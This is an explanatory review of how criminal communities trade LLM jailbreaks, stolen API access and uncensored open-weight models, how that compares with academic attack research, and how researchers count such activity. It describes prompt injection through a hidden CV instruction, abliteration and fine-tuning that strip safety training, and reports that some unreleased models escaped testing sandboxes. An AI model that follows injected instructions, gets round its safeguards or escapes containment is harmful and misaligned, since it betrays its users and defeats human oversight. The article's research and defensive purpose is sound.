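# How criminal communities share methods and models for misusing LLMs, and how this compares with academic research on LLM attacks

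## What criminal communities share, and where

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is trained on large amounts of text and answers written requests. Developers try to stop these models from helping with fraud, malware and other harm, but since late 2022 people on criminal forums and chat channels have traded ways to get that help. They post prompts, resell accounts, recommend models that don't refuse, and teach each other how to use them. The trade follows practices these communities established long before LLMs existed, and some of the goods are fake.

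### How a model comes to refuse, and how people get round it

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of internet text, which gives it both useful and harmful abilities. At this point it does not refuse any requests. They then adjust it in stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes in its guide to attacks on AI systems. The first stage is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on chosen data to change its behaviour, in this case a fairly small set of ideal answers. Next, people compare alternative answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the LLM to write answers that score well on those predictions. If people prefer a polite refusal to working ransomware, the LLM learns to refuse such requests.

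Safety training does not delete what the model learned earlier. NIST points out that attackers can later target this training to "recover or re-enable" the harmful abilities, and jailbreaking depends on that. So developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and staff watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. "Safeguards" means the training, filters and account monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes that company's approach, which includes written policies, training, testing and real-time enforcement.

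Using several layers of safeguards does not stop every attack. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Researchers usually report such results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets an answer the evaluator judges harmful. The rate therefore depends on who evaluates the answers, which requests they choose and how many attempts they allow.

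A jailbreak is input a user writes to make a model answer a request that its safeguards would have it refuse. Ways around a safeguard differ in what the attacker has to control, and a jailbreak requires only the ability to type into the model. Jailbreaks are worth posting on a forum because they are text, which is easy to copy, and because some can be reused. NIST notes that some work across many different requests and some carry over from one model to another.

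Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads, so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. The attacker needs to control a document or web page, but not the chat window. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of words with no firm boundary between them, so it may follow the hidden instruction. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection but is the attacker in a jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison, who had helped to popularise the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objected when an earlier edition of the NIST guide classified jailbreaking as a form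 of it, calling this a misclassification (Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, January 2024).

The remaining route is to change the model itself. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its parameters (the numbers set in training) are public. Some people alter these models to get an uncensored model, which rarely refuses requests because it never had safety training or because someone undid that training. Fine-tuning can undo it, and so can abliteration, which edits a model's parameters to suppress refusals without retraining it. Once the model is on a private computer, the developer can't filter its answers and has no account to ban. For this reason, the 2026 edition of the international report singles out open-weight models as the ones whose misuse is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks,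 Recommends Solutions*. Open-weight models are less capable than closed ones, though perhaps not by much, since the November 2025 update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### The places of exchange

An underground forum is an online discussion site, open to all or by invitation, where people discuss and trade criminal tools and services. Like other message boards, it is divided into boards for broad subjects, each containing threads of posts. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages going back over 15 years. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched this collection for discussion of AI. Some of the sites in it open in an ordinary browser, and others only through anonymity networks such as Tor. Their subjects include stolen accounts, cheating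 at video games, manipulating Google's search rankings and romance scams. Much of the discussion is not criminal. Members also talk about their day jobs and hobby projects, and lately they worry that AI will take their jobs.

Invitation-only forums are harder to observe. Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, spent about a year and a half quietly copying one of them, a Russian and English site with a history of more than 18 years. It held some 1.1 million posts and claimed about 85,000 registered members, only about 34,000 of whom had ever posted. Around 80 per cent of the text was in Russian, and members discussed some subjects in only one of the two languages, so an observer who read only English would miss those discussed only in Russian. The researchers also left out one section that only the most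 privileged members could enter, and what such members say among themselves is mostly out of researchers' reach.

Sellers find customers on the forums, but much of the selling then moves to Telegram, a messaging app whose channels let one person broadcast to many subscribers. *AI in the underground*, a survey of such posts up to April 2026 by the security company Sophos, describes a trader who advertises AI-made personas for romance fraud on several forums. The trader also keeps a Telegram channel, which links to a website where customers build the personas themselves.

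Marketplaces are mainly for selling rather than discussion. They have long dealt in stolen passwords and card numbers, and Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes new demand for LLM credentials in underground markets. Some sellers operate openly. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) describes a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals that anyone could find through Google, with five subscription tiers on a public page and a cryptocurrency checkout.

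Criminals also use public sites they do not own, such as GitHub and similar sites where developers publish model parameters. These sites serve millions of legitimate users, and forum members use them as a free source of tools. Sophos found a forum member who, in April 2026, recommended a free AI assistant for security testing that was publicly available on GitHub, and urged other members to explore what else legitimate tools could do for them. In such cases the forum links to the tool and endorses it, but does not host it, so taking down the thread would not remove the tool.

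Hobbyist communities that aren't criminal also swap prompts and modified models, usually on ordinary social sites. People do this for fun, to get fiction or images that the big providers won't produce, or because getting past a refusal is a puzzle. Hughes and colleagues describe growing "legitimate, quasi-legitimate, and criminal" groups with much the same habits, and count prompt-sharing circles as subcultures in their own right. A fraudster can copy a jailbreak that a hobbyist posted for amusement, so finding one on a criminal forum is weak evidence of who wrote it.

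LLM developers also monitor these places. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, so developers may find and block a working jailbreak that someone posts openly.

### How the forums worked before LLMs

Hughes and colleagues describe how, in the 1980s and early 1990s, small numbers of fairly skilled people built their own tools and compared notes on bulletin boards. The web then brought in many newcomers, whom experienced members called "skids" (from "script kiddies"). These newcomers ran programs that others had written and that they barely understood, though some of them picked up real skill.

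Buyers found these tools hard to set up, so a side trade grew in helping to configure them. Producers noticed that they could earn more by bundling the tool with the help and charging for the result. Under this model, known as cybercrime as a service, a customer pays somebody to knock a website offline instead of buying a program to do it. By the 2000s, different groups specialised in tasks such as breaking into systems or renting out networks of hijacked computers. Most cybercrime now relies on ready-made scripts, templates and services.

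Novices in this economy never needed to know much. Without a chatbot, they would usually download a malware script that already works rather than write their own, and these scripts are often free once they have become less effective. To make a difference, an LLM has to be more useful to novices than these scripts are.

These communities are also much better at adapting than at inventing. They take mature technology and find a business model for it. Hughes and colleagues say that new classes of vulnerability "rarely if ever" come out of the underground, because it lacks the money, skills and organisation for research. Academic researchers, security companies and government agencies discover most of them.

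Members don't use real names, so they judge each other by their record. They earn standing by posting, giving away useful things and getting approval from customers. Sophos describes a trader who had more than four years of history, over 400 posts and more than 600 positive reactions when launching a marketplace for stolen corporate data in March 2026. Another ran competitions that offered $50 for useful programs that members made and shared. Members now also use chatbots to write long, bullet-pointed explainers of basic security concepts, hoping to look knowledgeable. Other members hate this, and one complained to the owners that "forums are inherently human."

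Criminals also constantly cheat each other. Forums have arbitration sections where buyers can complain about sellers, but the cheating continues, and sellers now also use AI products in their scams. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in scams during the first half of 2026, generally involving fake offers of access to Claude. Other sellers deliver a different product from the one they advertised. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that researchers from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one "unrestricted" hacking AI. It was a wrapper, a service that passes requests to someone else's model under its own name, usually with added instructions. This one used an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act as an AI without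 limits. Its answers rehashed public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised virus generator did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid.

### What changes hands

The goods fall into four kinds.

The **prompts** that members share are mostly jailbreaks, along with templates for particular tasks. Sophos found that members who present themselves as experienced AI users post them with notes on what worked. Some see nothing new in jailbreaking. In late 2025, one forum user told another, "It's just social engineering except its AI," putting it in the same category as persuading a clerk to reveal a password.

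Criminal communities sell **access** to models through accounts, subscriptions and API keys, which are codes that let a program call a model directly and charge the use to an account. 龙 reports in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, relaying a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst, that sellers in 2026 offered access to the leading companies' models at up to 97 per cent off, and that some promised a free replacement if the provider banned the account. Some of this access is stolen, and the victim pays the bill.

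**Models.** Hardly any forum members can build a model, so they share knowledge of which uncensored open-weight models exist and which are good. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a 2026 survey by the security company ReliaQuest, found whole threads that list and rank these models.

**Advice** ranges from how to set up an account to paid work by specialists. ReliaQuest reproduces a thread in which a member asked for help building an AI call centre and got many offers. Sophos has seen more such hiring since January 2026, including by people who used to recruit coders and smooth talkers and now advertise for prompt engineers.

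OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months forum members were reselling OpenAI credit, discussing jailbreaks and advertising chatbots supposedly made for crime. WormGPT became the best known of these. According to Hughes and colleagues, new products of this kind kept appearing on the major forums until late 2024, although discussion of them had been falling since the start of that year as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024 working jailbreaks became scarce and short-lived, and some of the discussion moved to open-weight models. In January 2026 forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. In July *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on a Russian-speaking developer's commercial attack tool, and in September *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*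 (Markovic, 2026) covered another chatbot for rent. In November Google described thefts of AI access that had cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud bills. On 1 December Kommersant reported that sellers were still passing off general-purpose models as specialised hacking AI, for $60 to $700.

People who study this trade disagree about how much it changes what criminals can do. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP, warns that underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that "lower the skill threshold for attacks". Hughes and colleagues read thousands of threads and concluded that novices get little from these tools that they could not get from an old script.

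They also disagree about whether the methods come from published research. Academics publish attacks on LLMs openly, and a community that seldom invents methods but readily adapts them seems likely to use those attacks. But Hughes and colleagues also think that what experienced researchers achieve in a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide to what forum members can use, or would bother to use.

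## The main views on how much the sharing matters

People who disagree about how much the trade matters describe much the same market. Rapid7, a security company, argues in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) that the trade matters, while Hughes and colleagues think it matters much less. Both found wrappers, stolen accounts, scams and short-lived brands, and both found criminals using AI mostly for dull work such as drafting messages and debugging code. They disagree about whether doing this work faster leads to more crime. People who agree about the trade can still disagree about whether published research feeds it.

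### Cheaper and easier crime

Rapid7 argues that AI "lowers friction, increases speed, and expands the range of actors" who can do the routine work of cybercrime. Someone running a phishing campaign, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money, has to research targets, write convincing messages in the targets' language, perhaps forge a document, and answer replies. After a break-in, someone has to search the stolen files for anything worth selling or using for extortion. These jobs used to take time, skill or hired help. An LLM does them quickly and cheaply, so an existing crew can go after more victims, and a person who could do only some of the jobs can now attempt all of them.

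Rapid7 accepts that most of the products are repackaged versions of ordinary models, but thinks this is irrelevant because customers are paying for the convenience of a subscription, a Telegram bot, someone to ask for help and a promise of fewer logs. It thinks even a free chatbot with no technical merit can matter, by making crime look easy and safe to a novice. The company worries more about stolen AI accounts than about most stolen passwords, because a stolen API key gives the thief a capable model to use at every stage of an attack, while a password usually opens one service or one set of data. In The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (2025), Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace similarly said that an emerging market in jailbreaks as a service would "significantly lower the barrier to entry".

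In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) call the barrier to making an uncensored model "alarmingly low", because they identified more than 11,000 such models on a public hosting site and found ready-made scripts for producing more. They also found experienced forum members showing beginners how to build their own substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. If beginners can do that, shutting down the paid services achieves little. The evidence about beginners is thin, though. Only about a dozen of the forum listings they collected contained such instructions, and the listings don't show that anyone followed them successfully.

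Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) makes the strongest claims about how much the sharing matters. Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about criminal communities, says that in the first half of 2026 criminals stopped asking for so much help in public and began running models without safeguards on their own machines. If so, a forum might go quiet because its members have learned what they needed, and researchers who read only forums would mistake that success for failure. This is a good reply to the sceptics, but it is hard to test because Flashpoint treats both heavy posting and silence as support for its view. It also counted more than 22 million posts about criminal AI in those six months and presents them as evidence of a mature threat.

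Prices are a better test. Channel Insider's *Flashpoint*, a trade-press summary of the same research, reports that the average underground price of "initial access", a way into an organisation's network that one criminal sells to another, fell 69 per cent, from $1,427 to $439. Flashpoint's findings suggest that AI reduces the time, expertise and cost of an attack without necessarily making it more likely to succeed. The price would be expected to fall if break-ins had become easier. But a glut of stolen passwords would also push it down, and Flashpoint counted 7.4 million computers infected with malware that steals such data.

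### If skill was never the limit

Hughes and colleagues use an earlier model that treats cybercrime as a kind of start-up business. People who want to use a technology for crime must first overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill. Those who succeed then look for ways to grow, run into bottlenecks and defenders, and eventually reach saturation, when too many of them are chasing the same victims. Lowering a barrier to entry increases crime only if that barrier was what held people back.

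One view is that tools that write code do little for most criminal businesses, because a lack of coding skill wasn't what held them back. Novices could already get working scripts, and writing code is a small part of the work. The hard parts are administration, managing customers, and getting the money out while police and platforms try to stop it. And when AI makes something easier for everyone, such as producing spam websites, each website earns less.

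They also think that safeguards work even though people can get round them. Many schemes on these forums earn very little, sometimes a few hundred dollars a week, and replacing a broken jailbreak every few days can wipe out the profit. A determined attacker will get through anyway, but high-volume crime needs tools that keep running. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the price of criminal services as a rough guide to how much trouble safeguards cause criminals. In 2023 a forum seller offered fake nude images of women at $1 each, and customers have less reason to pay for such a service if mainstream tools will make the images for them.

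They also don't expect chatbots to train many new hackers. Newcomers join forums for instruction, but just as much for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot is poor at providing.

Much of this case rests on Hughes and colleagues finding hardly any trade in AI tools for the technical side of crime. When forum members find a method that makes money, others usually start selling tools and guides for it. But the study covered only forums that anyone can join. The researchers accept that closed groups may behave differently and that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord, but they would expect a big advance there to spread to the forums too.

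They advise governments and industry "don't panic", but mainly about hacking. They consider harassment more urgent, especially harassment of women, which mainstream tools and social media make easy. Their argument depends on safeguards, so it gives no reason to relax them.

Some security companies agree with parts of this. ReliaQuest thinks criminals mostly abuse existing AI services because building an effective attack tool is expensive, difficult and still unreliable. Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their toolkits for deceiving people, even though LLMs ought to help most with that kind of work.

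### Research as a supplier

Hughes and colleagues say that criminals rarely invent techniques but are good at adapting them, which could support the argument that research feeds crime. Academics do invent techniques, and they often publish the code, prompts or test data as well. Publication would then give criminals techniques that they can adapt but are unlikely to invent themselves.

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, since updated), Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that break into computer systems. In such an agent, an LLM chooses and carries out the steps of an attack. Anyone who obtains the agent can point it at a new target, and it becomes more dangerous without further work as the underlying models improve. Half of the papers released the code or printed the attack prompts. Although 91 per cent explained how the researchers had protected their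 own experiment and 57 per cent acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, only 15 per cent reported a concrete step to prevent misuse. In 17 per cent, the researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those papers mentioned telling the developer.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) set out a rule for withholding details that could help attackers. For MLCommons, an organisation that publishes standard tests of AI systems, they measured how well eight open-weight models resist known jailbreaks. Before releasing anything, they asked whether it would only describe a flaw or also make it much easier or cheaper to exploit. The danger is greater when an attack works on many models, can run at scale, or affects open-weight models, since no developer can patch every copy. Nobody can take back a published result, so they judged each release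 by the worst harm it could realistically do, rather than the most likely harm. They published overall grades and the scoring rules, but only approved auditors can see the prompts, the code and which attacks were used. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, also omits its exact prompts, on the grounds that they could give attackers "operational uplift" without a matching benefit to research.

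Turning a paper's description of an attack into working code takes engineering, even when the description is complete, but researchers are now automating this step. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working programs, and *Paper2Skill* (2026) presents one that turns them into reusable testing packages. Both systems are meant for safety testing, but according to both papers, making attacks easier to reproduce may lower the barrier to misuse. If software can rebuild an attack from its description, withholding the code gives less protection than it used to.

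*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a paper involving the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers some evidence that withholding information about an attack still helps. The researchers left out significant details of a new attack and watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild it from the public paper. The engineers still needed substantial further research and development. Criminals with less training would presumably have more difficulty, at least with an attack this complicated.

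All of this concerns what criminals could do with research. Happe and Cito counted what researchers release, which doesn't show how much of it criminals adopt.

### Research as a warning

Other researchers reply that criminals don't need their papers. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) points out that jailbreaks, uncensored models and ways to strip a model's safety training already exist, so another jailbreak that is no stronger gives attackers little. Defenders gain more because they can study why the model failed and build a defense against the jailbreak. The paper also argues that researchers should find these weaknesses now, while models can't yet carry out harmful instructions on their own in extremely harmful ways.

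That last premise is weaker now, since Hughes and colleagues note that a few unreleased models have since escaped sandboxes, the closed environments that developers use for testing. As models become more capable, finding their weaknesses becomes more urgent, but publishing one carelessly also does more harm.

*Blind Compliance* (2026) argues that a paper explaining why a well-known jailbreak works is more likely to help security researchers than jailbreakers, who already have the jailbreak. Jailbreaking communities share their methods freely, it says, but people outside those communities have hardly studied these methods. *Moral Combat* (2026), which describes a way to disguise harmful requests as moral ones, admits that malicious users could copy the method but calls publication essential because it pushes developers to build better safeguards.

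Lin and colleagues are alarmed by the trade but comfortable publishing about it, because they believe the benefits of their study "substantially outweigh" its small added risks. They proposed no new way of making uncensored models, and they reported their findings to six hosting platforms, two of which promised improvements. They also plan to release a list of the uncensored models they identified, which could help platforms decide what to remove but could also help criminals find models to use.

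Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory attacks are mostly irrelevant to ordinary crime. They compare these attacks with Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Researchers know Rowhammer well, but criminals hardly use it because simpler methods work.

Two of these defences of publication, that jailbreaks are everywhere and that they rarely last a week, are hard to reconcile. If working jailbreaks have become scarce, as Hughes and colleagues report, a new one in a paper could be valuable to criminals. Someone who wants to publish can still argue that criminals can use uncensored models instead, or that research attacks are too complicated for forum members to bother with.

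### Who gains from each view

Security companies gain when customers are worried. Flashpoint's chief executive, Josh Lefkowitz, warned in a company statement that criminals now need less expertise and that "the only way to keep pace is with primary-source intelligence", which Flashpoint sells. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence* places a count of 2.6 million underground posts above a list of product features. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) calls the threat "not speculative" on a page where readers can request a demonstration.

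Flashpoint's sales case is also hard to reconcile with its findings. It says criminals have moved to private machines, where outsiders can't see them, but also that they do most of their development in closed forums and chats that its analysts can watch. Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon".

But companies that sell protection don't always exaggerate the threat. In *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, Sophos reported fewer than 100 posts about AI on two criminal forums, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. A year later, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found that many criminals were still sceptical, and in 2026 Sophos cautioned that many of criminals' claims about AI were unvalidated. Rapid7 also warns its readers about hype. Security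 companies can see into closed channels that most academics can't enter, so their evidence shouldn't be ignored, though it is most persuasive when it makes their own products seem less necessary.

AI developers can also profit from alarm. Hughes and colleagues argue that dramatic warnings make AI look powerful to investors and encourage regulation that only large companies can afford to follow.

Academics also have interests of their own. Lin and colleagues present the first systematic study of an alarming threat, and their study is more important if the threat is serious. Hughes and colleagues use a collection of forum posts held at their own research centre, which is more valuable if forums give an accurate picture of crime. They declare no competing interests, but surprising results also attract attention, and the University of Edinburgh promoted their study as the first of its kind. Researchers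 who publish attacks are usually the first to judge whether publishing is safe, and they need publications. Six leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that neglect ethics, according to Happe and Cito, so researchers have a stronger reason to consider the risks of publishing.

MLCommons has a practical reason for secrecy, because a test loses its value once developers can train their models on its questions. Several members of its team also work for companies that build or sell AI, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and those companies have reason to want working attacks kept private.

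### What divides them

**What sellers deliver.** Lin and colleagues describe an earlier study that traced 212 criminal AI services to eight underlying models. Hughes and colleagues take such repackaging as a sign that little has changed, whereas Rapid7 thinks the packaging is what customers want. Settling this would require finding out whether customers can do things they couldn't do before and whether they keep paying, not just which model each product uses.

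**How long jailbreaks work.** Safeguards slow criminals down only if jailbreaks keep failing and the criminals have to deal with the failures themselves. A subscription seller who replaces each broken jailbreak does this for every customer. The type of crime also matters, since a jailbreak that works for a few days may be enough to write one piece of malware but not to run a scam for months.

**What modified models add.** An uncensored model on a criminal's own computer keeps working, unlike a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues reply that such models are slower, less capable and demanding to run. These weaknesses matter only for tasks that need a strong model and that mainstream models refuse. For example, writing a polite email asking a company to pay an invoice requires neither a strong model nor a jailbreak.

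The amount of talk about AI on criminal channels may not show how much criminals use it. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted 13.6 million Telegram posts advertising AI services in October 2026, more than double the September figure. Criminal use of AI is unlikely to have doubled in a month, but a few sellers reposting the same advertisement could produce such a jump. Reading the conversations gives a better idea of what people are trying to do. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study of 163 forum threads from 2025, in which repurposing mainstream AI services was one of four main themes. But forum members may boast about things they never did, and those who have found something profitable have good reason to keep quiet.

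Ideas also pass from jailbreakers to academics. *Blind Compliance* analyses a jailbreak whose creator publicly takes credit for it, and Maple and colleagues took their attacks from practitioners' reports and community submissions as well as from papers. When a method was already circulating, criminals learned little from a paper about it, though the paper may have made the method easier to use. To show that research supplied the method for a crime, someone would need to find a method that appeared first in a paper, then among criminals, and then in an attack.

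## How researchers find and count what is shared

Researchers can't survey a random sample of criminals about how they use AI, so they mostly study text that outsiders can copy from forums. Their counts range from 25 listings in ten months to more than 17 million posts in one month. Most of that difference comes from where they looked, which words they searched for and what they counted as one item.

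### Copying the forums

Researchers usually start by scraping, in which a program opens a site's pages one after another and saves the text. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre used scraping to build CrimeBB, the collection that Hughes and colleagues used. In 2023 CrimeBB held about 54 million posts in 5.3 million threads from 16 forums, according to *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023), which searched it for discussion of software vulnerabilities. It has roughly doubled since, so a rise in the number of AI posts it contains could come partly from its overall growth.

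Scraping captures years of conversation among people who weren't talking to a researcher. It can't recover private messages, and what people wrote may not match what they did. Academics can get CrimeBB by signing a licence agreement, so another team could check the work. Hughes and colleagues point out that AI companies and security firms generally don't publish the data behind their reports.

The study's main sample was 97,895 threads from the CrimeBB archive, and the researchers read only some of them. The University of Edinburgh announced that the team had "analysed a dataset of 100 million posts", but that figure is for the whole archive.

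### Searching for words

To find talk about AI, Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". If a term appeared in the name of a board, they took every thread on that board. If it appeared anywhere in a thread, they took the whole thread, because replies often make little sense without the opening post. This gave them 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025.

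They then dropped every thread begun before November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left the 97,895. About 88 per cent of the matching threads were older than ChatGPT, and most of those can't have been about chatbots. Some of the search terms are common words. "Model" also matches a phone model or the woman in a romance scammer's photographs, and "prompt" matches a computer's command prompt. The researchers deliberately searched broadly and planned to filter the results afterwards. The 97,895 threads were counted because they contain certain words, and many of them have nothing to do with AI. The cut-off date also removed any recent AI posts inside older threads. The researchers assumed there were few of these, because forums usually expect members to start a new thread for a new subject.

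*The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2020), a study of people on infidelity forums who discuss spying on their partners, shows how poorly keyword search can work. The researchers labelled 750 threads by hand and compared their labels with the results of a keyword filter. The filter scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It missed many relevant threads and included many irrelevant ones, partly because words like "record" have many ordinary uses.

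Keyword searches work better for tracking a distinctive name over time. Hughes and colleagues searched for individual products and found fewer than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time, despite its fame in the press.

### Two shares of 0.2 per cent

Two studies of the trade searched for narrower things and checked the results by hand. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked for criminal services built on LLMs by searching nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023, filtered them with GPT-4 and read those that remained. This left 25 listings, which advertised 14 services. For their later study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues searched three forums for 1,124 terms taken from the models' names. They collected 16,106 listings and kept 32.

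The two shares are almost identical:

- 25 ÷ 13,353 = 0.19 per cent
- 32 ÷ 16,106 = 0.20 per cent

The researchers found this kind of AI in about 0.2 per cent of the listings their searches returned. This isn't its share of all activity on criminal forums, because nobody counted the listings that didn't match. If the nine sites in the first study carried a million listings in all, and the 25 were the only real examples, the true share would be 0.0025 per cent, about 75 times smaller. Adding another vague search term would have returned more irrelevant listings and lowered the 0.2 per cent, even if criminals had done nothing differently. The 25 may also be too low, since the searches would have missed any seller who used none of the terms. The two studies used different terms on different sets of sites to look for different things, so the match between their percentages is probably a coincidence.

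The figure is still useful because it shows how rare real listings are among keyword matches, and why someone has to check the matches by hand. An automatic filter that was right 95 per cent of the time, on both real and irrelevant listings, would keep about 24 of the 25 real listings, but also about 666 of the 13,328 irrelevant ones. Only about 3 per cent of the 690 listings it kept would be real. This is the base-rate problem: when real listings are rare, even a small error rate on the rest can produce more false finds than true ones.

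Flashpoint advertises a count of 2.6 million "AI-related" posts in five months. (Enterprise Security Tech gives 2.5 million, for January to May 2025.) Flashpoint doesn't explain what made a post AI-related or whether anyone checked a sample, so its number is better compared with the 13,353 than with the 25 found to be genuine. Nor can the 0.2 per cent share be used to estimate how many of Flashpoint's posts are genuine, because that share depends on the search terms, and Flashpoint's are unknown.

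*Threat Zone 2026* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, draws on just over 7,400 forum and Telegram posts that mention AI models and tools. That is about one post for every 350 in Flashpoint's count, though both counts may be correct. Sources also disagree about when the talk began. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reports only isolated posts about AI-powered attacks before 2025, whereas *Malla*, by Lin and colleagues, reports that listings for criminal AI services grew from two to 12 during July and August 2023.

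Reposted advertisements also inflate these totals, as Flashpoint acknowledges. In the study of infidelity forums, 94 per cent of the top user's posts were the same advertisement for spyware. Flashpoint also says it changes its search queries as the subject changes. Its total rose from 8.8 million posts in September 2026 to 17.4 million in October, and if it changed the queries between those months, some of the rise came from that change.

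Numbers also change meaning as people repeat them. Flashpoint counted 22 million posts "discussing or advertising" AI for criminal activities in the first half of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) describes these as posts in which "criminal AI toolkits" came up. A post asking whether ChatGPT could write a scam message would fit the first description but not the second.

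The count of 212 criminal services in *Malla* should also be read with care, because only 14 of them came from underground sites. The other 198 were projects on two public websites where anyone can publish a chatbot. Lin and colleagues counted a project as malicious if it gave a usable harmful answer at least once in three tries at the same request.

### Sorting threads by topic

Hughes and colleagues had 97,895 threads, too many for a small team to read, so they used a topic model, which is software that groups similar texts without being told the subjects in advance. It turned each thread into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for threads with similar meanings. It then looked for clusters of at least ten threads and left the rest unsorted. It found 122 topics, and the researchers judged that 11 of them were about AI. They never counted more than 100 threads a month in those 11 topics.

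They tested the model on six boards on one site that were specifically about AI, where sorting should have been easy, but it left 43.7 per cent of the threads unsorted. The monthly counts therefore omit many threads, and the omissions aren't random, because a new trick discussed in only four threads can't form a topic. The method tracks familiar subjects well but is bad at detecting new methods, which people worry about most. Mischinger and colleagues had a similar problem with their Russian and English forum, where even the best of four versions left about 451,000 of 821,263 paragraphs unsorted.

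A topic count also doesn't show why people stopped talking about something. Discussion of criminal chatbots fell as members turned to jailbreaking. Discussion of using AI to mass-produce web articles fell too, but Hughes and colleagues think this was because the technique worked, and members who had settled on a method no longer needed to ask. The two declines would look much the same on a graph, so the researchers had to read the threads to tell them apart.

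### Asking an LLM to choose

Hughes and colleagues also had an open-weight LLM go through all 97,895 threads, which took four days. They were interested in "vibe coding", which means getting an LLM to write a program from plain-language requests while paying little attention to the code. The LLM had to give each thread one of five labels:

- AI coding had helped the member overcome a barrier
- it had changed how the member worked
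- the member was using it
- the member was only talking about it
- other

It put 97.3 per cent of threads under "other" and flagged the remaining 2,603.

When the researchers read the flagged threads, about 80 per cent were relevant, but the specific label was almost always wrong. They had tested the LLM on 100 threads beforehand and found the results acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads had received either of the first two labels, so the test was too small to expose the problem. The error matters because the LLM labelled 106 threads "overcome a barrier", and people disagree most about whether AI helps novices overcome barriers. If the researchers had counted the labels without reading the threads, the number they published would have been almost meaningless.

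The 80 per cent figure applies only to the threads that the LLM flagged. The researchers didn't measure how many relevant threads it missed among the 95,292 it labelled "other". If 2 per cent of those were relevant, the LLM would have missed about 1,900, nearly as many as the roughly 2,080 it correctly found.

Hughes and colleagues had asked the LLM classifier about vibe coding, so even a perfectly accurate one would have given them a distorted picture. The threads it picked looked like better evidence because they were longer, more detailed and more obviously about AI than the rest. But they were overwhelmingly about AI coding, which is a small part of what members discuss. The random and topic-based samples turned up far more common uses of AI that were absent from the LLM's selection. The researchers concluded that the LLM's sample, taken alone, would have been "wholly misleading". Anyone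 relying on it would have thought that criminals used AI mainly to write code, when they used it more for low-level fraud and money-making schemes.

### Reading the threads

Hughes and colleagues combined three samples for close reading: 300 threads drawn at random, spread across forums and dates; another 300 spread across the topics from their topic model; and the 2,603 that the LLM had flagged. Two researchers read these 3,203 threads and grouped what they found into themes. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing the live sites.

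A reader can recognise a joke, a sales pitch or a member describing a legitimate day job, which no other method here does reliably. But the researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the reader's judgement. Random samples of this size also tend to miss rare threads. If one thread in a thousand described an important new method, the collection would hold about 98 such threads, but a random sample of 300 would include none about three times out of four, so it makes sense to combine a random sample with a targeted one.

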